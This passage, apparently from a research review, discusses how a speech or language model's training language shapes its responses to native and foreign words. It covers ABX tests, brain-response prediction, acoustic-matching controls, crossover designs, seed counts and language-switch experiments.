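For example, suppose the first entry of a vector depends on the speaker, and the second is 1 for one Dutch vowel and −1 for another. Let A be (0, 1), X be (10, 1) and B be (9, −1). A and X are the same vowel, but X is much closer to B, so the ABX test counts an error. A probe can still identify every vowel correctly by learning to ignore the first entry.

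Response strength would also barely reflect the vowel. The norm of X is 10.05, and setting the second entry to zero would lower it only to 10. A network could therefore lose all its information about Dutch vowels while its response weakened by only 0.5%. The same problem arises in text models when a few directions dominate the norm.

Both the Dutch study and Gubian and colleagues used probes on speech sounds, so the choice between probes and ABX tests can't explain why the Dutch study found a clearer advantage. One likely reason is that the Dutch study also tested words, for which the advantage was visible even without trained probes. The study's advantage for individual sounds was fairly small, which the researchers attribute to the many sounds that Dutch shares with English and other European languages.

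The type of speech probably contributed too. The gap between the Dutch model and the others was generally larger for conversations than for audiobooks, and only the Dutch model had been trained on conversations. Part of its advantage may come from familiarity with conversational speech.

Earlier ABX results were mixed. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) reports that a previous study found no native-language advantage in wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, a similar network. But Millet and colleagues found one with an ABX test, using French and English models trained on 600 hours each. An ABX test can therefore detect the advantage, but a negative result is only weak evidence that a model lacks it.

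The layer also matters when a network processes an unfamiliar language. Whisper is a speech recognition model from OpenAI. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) found that using an earlier layer of its encoder improved transcription for five of seven languages that Whisper doesn't explicitly support. A test of only the last layer could therefore underestimate how well a network can process foreign speech.

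### Predicting the brain responses of Dutch listeners

Another way to compare networks is to see how well their activations predict native listeners' brain responses. Millet and King (2021) did this in *Inductive biases, pretraining and fine-tuning jointly account for brain responses to speech*, using fMRI recordings of 102 Dutch speakers who each heard 60 Dutch sentences. One woman read all the sentences, so differences between voices couldn't affect the results.

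The researchers trained networks with the same design to transcribe Dutch, English or Bengali, using about 66 hours of speech for each. They also trained networks to classify everyday sounds and left others untrained. They used six networks of each kind, with different random starting weights. They fitted an encoding model to each network's activations and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual responses to other sentences.

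The English networks predicted the responses about as well as the Dutch ones, with no significant difference. The Bengali networks did worse than both. Because English sounds more like Dutch than Bengali does, Millet and King conclude that experience with similar speech sounds makes a network's activations more like those of a Dutch listener's brain.

Poor training could also have lowered the Bengali networks' score. They were the worst at transcription, with a word error rate of 85%, compared with 78% for English and 59% for Dutch. But the English networks transcribed much less accurately than the Dutch ones and still matched their score, so transcription accuracy can't explain the whole pattern.

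On average, the networks trained on everyday sounds predicted the responses about as well as the Dutch networks did. They did better in the primary auditory cortex, which handles the early processing of sound. Much of the match between a network and a listener's brain therefore does not depend on the listener's language.

The follow-up by Millet and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 models with the brain responses of 412 listeners who spoke English, French or Mandarin. Models trained on the listeners' native language predicted those responses better than models trained on a non-native language, but the average correlation differed by only 0.002. In areas of the temporal lobe that process speech, an untrained model reached 67% of the native model's score, and one trained on sounds other than speech reached 87%.

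Neither experiment can show a weaker response, because Millet and King rescaled every unit's activations before making their predictions, and a correlation doesn't depend on overall size anyway.

### Controls for acoustic similarity

A researcher measuring response strength in a speech model can borrow several controls from these studies. The most important is to match known and unknown words on their acoustic distance to the nearest native word. One way to measure this distance is to count the speech sounds that differ, as Matusevych and colleagues did between their test words. They also kept word durations within 10% of each other because their encoder was sensitive to length.

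Another option is to compare the recordings directly. *Which Languages Transfer Best to Warlpiri?* (2026) ranks languages by how similar they sound to Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia. It calculates the cosine similarity between each Warlpiri utterance and speech in another language, then averages the results. To adapt this method to single words, a researcher would use the similarity to the closest native word instead of an average.

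Each test word's acoustic distance to the nearest native word should be measured from the recordings or with a network other than the one under test. Distances from the tested network may already reflect its training, so matching on them could remove a real effect of familiarity. The nearest native word also has to be a different word from the one being tested. Otherwise every native word would have a distance of about zero, and no foreign word could be matched with it.

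Time-reversed speech helps to separate the effect of words from the effect of sound. Playing a recording backwards keeps its length, loudness and overall mix of frequencies, but makes the words unrecognisable. Suppose the mean norm is 10 for English and 7 for Malayalam, and reversing the recordings lowers these to 8 and 5. The gap is still 3, so word recognition can't explain it. If both norms fell to 6 instead, the gap would depend on something that reversal destroys.

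A difference between the responses to forward and reversed speech could come from the words or from the natural order of sounds, since many consonants sound strange backwards. A useful second test is to cut speech into pieces about as long as a single sound and shuffle them. This breaks up the words but preserves more of each sound, although the joins need smoothing so that clicks don't affect the response.

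An untrained network with the same design gives a baseline for the effects of sound and architecture alone. If Malayalam recordings already produce a 10% lower norm in that network, unfamiliarity can't explain that part of the gap. A network trained on sounds other than speech is a stricter baseline because it has learned to process sound but not language.

The speaker and recording conditions should stay the same too. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) took all its test recordings from one Dutch audiobook reader for this reason. A comparison between languages needs bilingual speakers, preferably ones who learned both as young children, because a strong accent could make the foreign words sound more native or the native words more foreign.

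Finally, the test should include both cognates and words that sound like native ones by accident. Dutch *hart* (heart) is a cognate that sounds much like its English equivalent, while *vellam* and *vellum* are unrelated in meaning. A network trained only on sound will probably treat the two cases alike if the resemblance is equally close. The test items for text models also include both kinds of word, but here the words have to match in pronunciation, not spelling.

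One advantage of speech models is that their training recordings often come with transcripts, even if the network never uses them, so researchers can label familiar words by counting how often each word occurs. A word that occurs 500 times is a reasonable candidate for a familiar word, and one that never occurs is unfamiliar by definition.

### A gap that disappears after matching

Suppose a researcher plays 100 English and 100 Malayalam words, all read by the same bilingual speaker, to a model trained on English. The researcher then sorts the words by their distance to the nearest other English word. The table shows invented values for the mean norm at one layer.

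| | English words | Malayalam words |
|---|---|---|
| Close to another English word | 80 words, mean norm 10 | 20 words, mean norm 10 |
| Far from any other English word | 20 words, mean norm 6 | 80 words, mean norm 6 |
| All words | 9.2 | 6.8 |

Without matching, the response to Malayalam is 26% weaker. The researcher then compares 20 close and 20 distant words from each language. Both averages are now (20 × 10 + 20 × 6) / 40 = 8, so there is no gap.

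The English words occur in the training data and the Malayalam words don't, but this makes no difference to the norm once the distances match. The original gap arose because most of the English words sound like other English words, while most of the Malayalam words don't. Treating a low norm as a sign of an unknown word would mislabel the 20 distant English words as unknown and miss the 20 Malayalam words that sound English.

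Distances vary continuously, so two broad groups might leave some difference unmatched. Pairing each Malayalam word with an English word at nearly the same distance would be better. If the Malayalam words still had a lower norm, unfamiliarity would be a more plausible explanation, but something else about the recordings could be responsible. Running the same recordings through a model trained on Malayalam would help distinguish between these explanations.

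## Changing the training language

Matching removes only the differences between words that a researcher has thought of. A stronger test of the training-data explanation uses the same words and recordings with a second model, trained on the other language. If the pattern of responses changes, the cause must be in the models.

### A two-by-two comparison

Take two models that differ only in the language of their training data, English for one and Hindi for the other. Both process the same English words and the same Hindi words, with these invented mean responses:

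| | English words | Hindi words |
|---|---|---|
| English-trained model | 10 | 7 |
| Hindi-trained model | 8 | 9 |

Each model responds more strongly to its own language, so exposure affects the response. If the Hindi-trained model had also responded 10 and 7, the gap would have come from the words, the recordings or the measure. The Hindi speaker might have talked more quietly, for example.

This design is called a crossover, and its result is the interaction:

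interaction = (R_EE − R_EH) − (R_HE − R_HH)

R is the response, with the first letter showing the training language and the second showing the language of the words. In the table, the interaction is (10 − 7) − (8 − 9) = 4. If both models respond 10 to words in one language and 7 to words in the other, the interaction is 3 − 3 = 0.

The average response is 9.5 when the word's language matches the model's training language and 7.5 when it doesn't. This difference of 2 is the matched advantage, which equals half the interaction. Averaged over both models, the response is 9 for English words and 8 for Hindi words, a difference of 1. The English-trained model's gap of 3 between English and Hindi words therefore splits into 1 for the words themselves and 2 for exposure.

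Subtraction can mislead when the measure is response strength, because separately trained models can differ in the overall size of their activations. If the Hindi-trained model responded 20 to English and 14 to Hindi, the interaction would be 3 − 6 = −3, although both models respond 30% less to Hindi than to English. Ratios avoid this problem. In this example, the ratio is (10/7) / (20/14) = 1, which means no interaction, while the table above gives (10/7) / (8/9), or about 1.6.

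An interaction shows that the training language matters, but not how. The Hindi-trained model has learned Hindi words, but it has also adapted to Hindi script, spelling and typical sentences. To isolate familiarity with words, a researcher could train two models on the same Hindi text, except that one model's text would contain no words from list A and the other's would contain none from list B. The script and the share of Hindi in training would be practically the same for both models, so an interaction between model and word list would point to experience with the particular words.

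Research on infants provides an early example of the crossover. During their first year, babies learning American English become better than babies learning Japanese at telling *r* from *l*. In *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021) trained the same algorithm on Japanese or American English and tested it on the sounds of both. They did this separately for read and spontaneous speech, with nearly equal hours and the same number of speakers in each language.

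The trained models reproduced the difference between the two groups of babies, but the units they learned were too brief and too acoustically detailed to be vowels or consonants. As in the simulation of the language familiarity effect, the native-language advantage appeared without any knowledge of words.

### What has to stay the same

A comparison of existing models can look like a crossover without being one. In *Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) describe a model whose training text was 58% Tamil. They called a feed-forward neuron Tamil-selective if at least 16 of the 20 tokens that activated it most strongly came from passages in Tamil script. In their model, 44% of active neurons were Tamil-selective and 7% were English-selective. In three Gemma 4 models from Google, 14% were Tamil-selective and 23% to 29% were English-selective.

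Exposure probably explains part of this difference, but Kumaresan and colleagues point out that the models also differ in architecture, tokenizer and other training data. For example, their tokenizer uses 1.55 tokens per Tamil word, compared with 2.29 for Gemma's. Like the earlier counts of language-specific neurons, these results don't measure response strength.

Statistical adjustment is a weak substitute for matched training, because the languages that are rare in a model's data also tend to be very different from its main language. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between training share and language distance in mostly English models. A correlation that high makes it hard to tell which of the two causes a gap.

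Even a researcher who trains every model from scratch can't hold everything constant, because adding a second language means either training for longer or using less of the first. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) did both. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. All the models had the same architecture and tokenizer.

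In one comparison, both models received 1,500 steps of English, and the bilingual one received another 1,500 in its second language. In the other, both trained for 3,000 steps, so the bilingual model saw half as much English. The researchers repeated each comparison with the same English documents for both models and with different ones. As a baseline, they measured how much English-only models differ when only the random seed changes. (The seed is a number that determines a model's random starting weights, among other things.)

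Mukherjee and colleagues measured geometry by locating 1,000 English concepts along 50 contrasts. For example, a model might place *wedding dress* nearer to *white* than to *red*. In all 32 comparisons, bilingual models differed from English-only models more than English-only models differed from each other. The differences were largest in the middle layers, and this pattern remained when the researchers rescaled all the vectors to the same length.

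Learning another language can thus change how a model represents English. Researchers running a crossover therefore can't treat the response to English words as a fixed baseline, and they need all four cells of the table.

### Speech encoders trained on English, French or Mandarin

A crossover of speech models usually relies on the ABX test, in which X should be closer to A (the same sound) than to B. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025), in *fastabx*, define the score as

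ABX accuracy = (triples in which X is closer to A + ½ × ties) / all triples

If A and B share a speaker and X has a different one, the test also measures whether the network represents the sound in a way that carries over between voices. Recordings differ in length, so the software usually aligns them in time before it calculates distances.

Yoo (2026), in *The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing*, used this test in a three-by-three crossover. (This study is separate from the comparison of norms in 31 languages by Yoo and colleagues.) Yoo trained a small four-layer network with 7.1 million parameters on read speech in English, French or Mandarin, then tested each version on all three languages. Each training run used 11.1 hours of speech, and Yoo repeated each run with ten seeds.

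In the first layer, the change in ABX accuracy from the start to the end of training was 2.2 percentage points better when the training and test languages matched. The advantage is small, but it was statistically significant in all four layers.

The language of the test mattered more than the training language. Averaged over the three training languages, accuracy fell by 0.015 for English, 0.016 for French and 0.051 for Mandarin. Mandarin accuracy fell by 0.047 even in the networks trained on Mandarin.

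Mandarin accuracy fell by 0.057 in the English-trained networks, and about four fifths of that drop also occurred in the Mandarin-trained networks. Without the Mandarin-trained networks for comparison, a researcher might have blamed the drop on lack of exposure. The published averages also imply that matching the training and test languages raised accuracy by only about 0.006 for Mandarin, so most of the overall advantage of 0.022 must come from English and French.

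Training on Mandarin made more difference for sounds that English lacks, such as Mandarin's tones. In the English-trained networks, accuracy fell by 0.038 more for these sounds than for sounds the two languages share. Training on Mandarin reduced this gap to 0.021.

### How the training objective reversed the change

Training on Mandarin made a network worse at telling Mandarin sounds apart. The reason seems to be the training objective, the task that the network learns to perform. In the crossover, the task was reconstruction. The network received a recording with 15% of its short frames hidden and had to fill in their exact contents.

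In a separate experiment with recordings of adults talking to children in English, Yoo compared reconstruction with a prediction task, in which the network had to pick the true next frame from a set of candidates. Both tasks used the same network design, recordings and seeds. The table shows the changes in first-layer ABX accuracy.

| Training task | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | −0.006 | −0.016 |
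| Prediction | +0.019 | +0.035 |

None of these networks had been trained on any Mandarin. In all ten seeds, they got worse at it with one task and better with the other.

The raw sound features fed into the network already gave an accuracy of about 0.73 in both languages. The first layer scored below that after training on reconstruction and above it after training on prediction. This is probably because reconstruction rewards a network for keeping every detail of the sound, including details that don't help tell speech sounds apart, while prediction rewards it for keeping whatever distinguishes the true continuation from the alternatives.

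The training task can therefore change how a network handles a foreign language, even if the network is never exposed to that language. It's unclear which way the effect would go in wav2vec 2.0, whose training task has elements of both.

Yoo also tried six other training setups, looking for the pattern seen in infants, who get better at native sounds and worse at foreign ones. In each setup, performance on the two languages changed in the same direction.

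### Why three seeds are often too few

Many studies of this kind train each model with three seeds. To see what this would have missed, Yoo repeated the significance tests on each of the 120 possible sets of three seeds from the ten.

| Effect, significant with ten seeds | Sets of three that also find it |
|---|---|
| Mandarin does better with prediction than with reconstruction | 100% |
| Mandarin accuracy falls with reconstruction | 84% |
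| Mandarin overtakes English with prediction | 70% |

Yoo's own first three seeds were among the 30% that missed the last effect (p = 0.073).

Part of the reason is that an average of three values is less precise than an average of ten. Three values also give a poor estimate of how much seeds vary, so the threshold for significance is higher. To be significant at the 5% level, an average change must exceed about 0.7 standard deviations of the seed-to-seed variation with ten seeds, but about 2.5 with three. An effect as small as 0.022 can easily fall between these two thresholds, and the same problem would arise in testing for a crossover of response strength.

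### Models that lost their first language

The crossover compares models that learned different languages. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) instead switched a model from one language to another partway through training, to imitate children adopted into families that speak a different language. These children usually forget their birth language, but as adults they can relearn its sounds unusually fast.

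The models transcribe speech. An encoder with 12 layers processes the sound, and a decoder writes the text one token at a time. The researchers used about 1,000 hours of recordings in each of English, French and German. In the main example, they trained a model on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French.

To track the model's German after the switch, they connected its changing encoder to a decoder from a model trained only on German. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy at predicting the next token of a German transcript fell to 25.9%. Accuracy with shuffled audio was 25.4%, so the decoder was getting almost no information from the audio and was guessing from the preceding text. By the end of training, the model did about as well in French as one trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%).

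German accuracy may have dropped because the old decoder couldn't read the encoder's new output, even if the encoder still held some information about German. The researchers therefore also trained probes to identify German speech sounds directly from each layer. The probes did better on the switched model than on a French-only model. This advantage was largest in layers 1 to 4, smaller in layers 5 to 8 and absent above that.

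Representational similarity analysis also showed a trace of German in the lowest four layers and almost none in the rest. The trace stopped shrinking after about 15,000 updates on French. On average over four language switches, the trace was strongest when training on the first language had lasted about 5,000 to 6,700 updates, and it was gradually weaker when that training had lasted longer.

Some of this trace might come from learning any language before French, rather than German in particular, because the French-only models had no earlier language. Plantinga and colleagues therefore trained a control model on English first and then French. English is related to German, so the control shows how much a model can gain from learning a related language. On the similarity measure, the trace averaged 8.3% for the German-first model and 6.3% for the control, with overlapping margins of error.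 These results are too close to separate the effect of exposure to German from the effect of exposure to a related language.

The models did differ in how quickly they learned German. The researchers trained all three kinds of model on German and counted the steps until accuracy reached 70%. The German-first model needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than the control. If the French-only model needed 1,000 steps, the German-first model would need 857 and the control about 983. Nearly all of the saving came from exposure to German itself.

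The team swapped groups of layers between the German-first and French-only models to find which layers the advantage came from. Swapping the lowest four layers reduced the advantage the most.

A model can therefore fail in a language and still show measurable effects of earlier training on it. If a model can't define *vellam* and responds to it weakly, the word may still have been in its training data. Anyone who claims a word is unfamiliar to a model should specify whether the word was absent from its training data or the model can't use it now. Researchers can test for earlier exposure by measuring relearning speed, though this requires further training.

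In this study, the training language changed abruptly and completely, whereas large language models usually train on a mixture of languages throughout. The three languages are also closely related, and most results come from only a few seeds. The team did not report response strength.

### The 2025 test of critical periods

People find a second language harder to learn later in life, and they forget a first language more easily if exposure to it ends early. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* tested whether HuBERT shows these effects. The experiment paired English with Japanese or French and varied how long the model trained on its first language before starting the second.

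Neither effect appeared. The longer HuBERT had trained on Japanese or French, the better it generally became at English afterwards. When it trained on English first, longer English training made it forget more English after the switch. Models that switched early improved at English as they learned the other language.

This result is compatible with the lasting traces of German because the two studies tested different things. The HuBERT test measured how well the model could use each language, and the German-first model also lost its ability to use German. The HuBERT test also examined only the ninth layer, while the traces of German were in the first four. With just two seeds per model, it could have missed small effects.

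### First languages in bilingual text models

The order of languages also matters in text models. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models, each with one of 15 first languages, from German to Japanese, and English as the second. Training lasted 64,000 steps. They added English at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps, so models that started English later had a more dominant first language and saw less English.

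The models were tested on pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, and their results were compared with those of an English-only model. When English training started late, the first language's influence was much more closely related to its grammatical distance from English. When training in both languages started together, this relationship was weak and not significant.

The effect depended on more than how much text the model saw in each language. When the researchers trained further models on the same unequal amounts but mixed the languages from the beginning, the first language had less influence. Two models trained on the same share of a language can therefore process it differently.

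Script made a difference too. The team rewrote seven of the first languages, including Hindi and Arabic, in Latin letters and trained new models on them. When a translation in the first language preceded the English sentences, that language helped more in Latin letters than in its original script. The language itself was the same, so a difference between models trained on Hindi and on French may be partly due to script.

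To find grammar units, Issam and colleagues selected the 5% of units that responded most strongly to grammatical sentences relative to ungrammatical ones, measured at the last token. Switching these units off lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while switching off random units lowered it by less than 1 point.

They then counted how many of these units any two models shared. When English had been present from the start, the models' first languages made no significant difference to the overlap. When English began later, models whose first languages had similar grammar shared more units. The correlation between grammatical distance and overlap was −0.23 when English began at 16,000 steps. So the first language affects which units respond to English grammar, and a researcher running a crossover should choose units separately in each model.

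The number of shared units also fell with less English training. Issam and colleagues suggest that less exposure to English leads to sparser activity. Their count can't show this, because the method always selects the same number of units. A smaller overlap means that the sets of units the models relied on differed more, but those units could have been just as active.

The grammar units were most common in layers 5 to 7 of 12 when the English sentences appeared alone, but in layers 10 and 11 when each sentence followed its translation in the first language. Someone who measured only the middle layers could mistake this shift for a weaker response to English.

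### Response strength under different training mixes

Only one of these controlled training studies comes close to measuring response strength directly. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained four GPT-2-style models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up from 90% to 20% of the training data, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest equally. All the models used tokenizers built from equal amounts of each language.

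The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model. Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes the model's activity as a set of features, but it also tracks how features in one layer affect later layers. English text activated groups of related features more strongly than text in the other languages did. This gap shrank as the share of English in the training data fell, which is evidence that a language's share of the training data affects how strongly the model responds to it.

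Some of the gap remained when each of the five languages made up 20% of the training data. Training share can't explain this remaining gap, or why Mandarin accuracy fell in networks trained on Mandarin. Tokenization may partly explain the gap. Harrasse and colleagues found that even their balanced tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers then recombined.

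The measurements cover the transcoder's features, not the norm of the residual stream. The comparison also only goes from training data dominated by English to data with equal shares of each language, and no other language becomes dominant. A model trained on 90% Arabic would show whether the gap reverses.

These controlled studies also use very small models, with 7 million to 310 million parameters. Sin and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues found gaps between languages in models with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. Training a large model many times is expensive, so nobody knows how well the results carry over to larger models. Most of the studies cover only a few languages, many of them European.

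Response strength could still be tested on a small scale. The design by Mukherjee and colleagues already includes models trained on equal amounts of English and Dutch, and others trained on equal amounts of English and Indonesian. A researcher could give Dutch and Indonesian words to both kinds of model and compare the norms at each layer. Both languages use Latin letters, and both kinds of model are trained on the same amount of English. Indonesian has borrowed many Dutch words, such as *kantor* (office, from *kantoor*), so these would need their own group. If the ratio of norms showed an interaction between training language and word language across ten seeds, exposure would be affecting response strength. The researcher could then repeat the test with words removed from the training text to see whether familiarity with individual words also has an effect.
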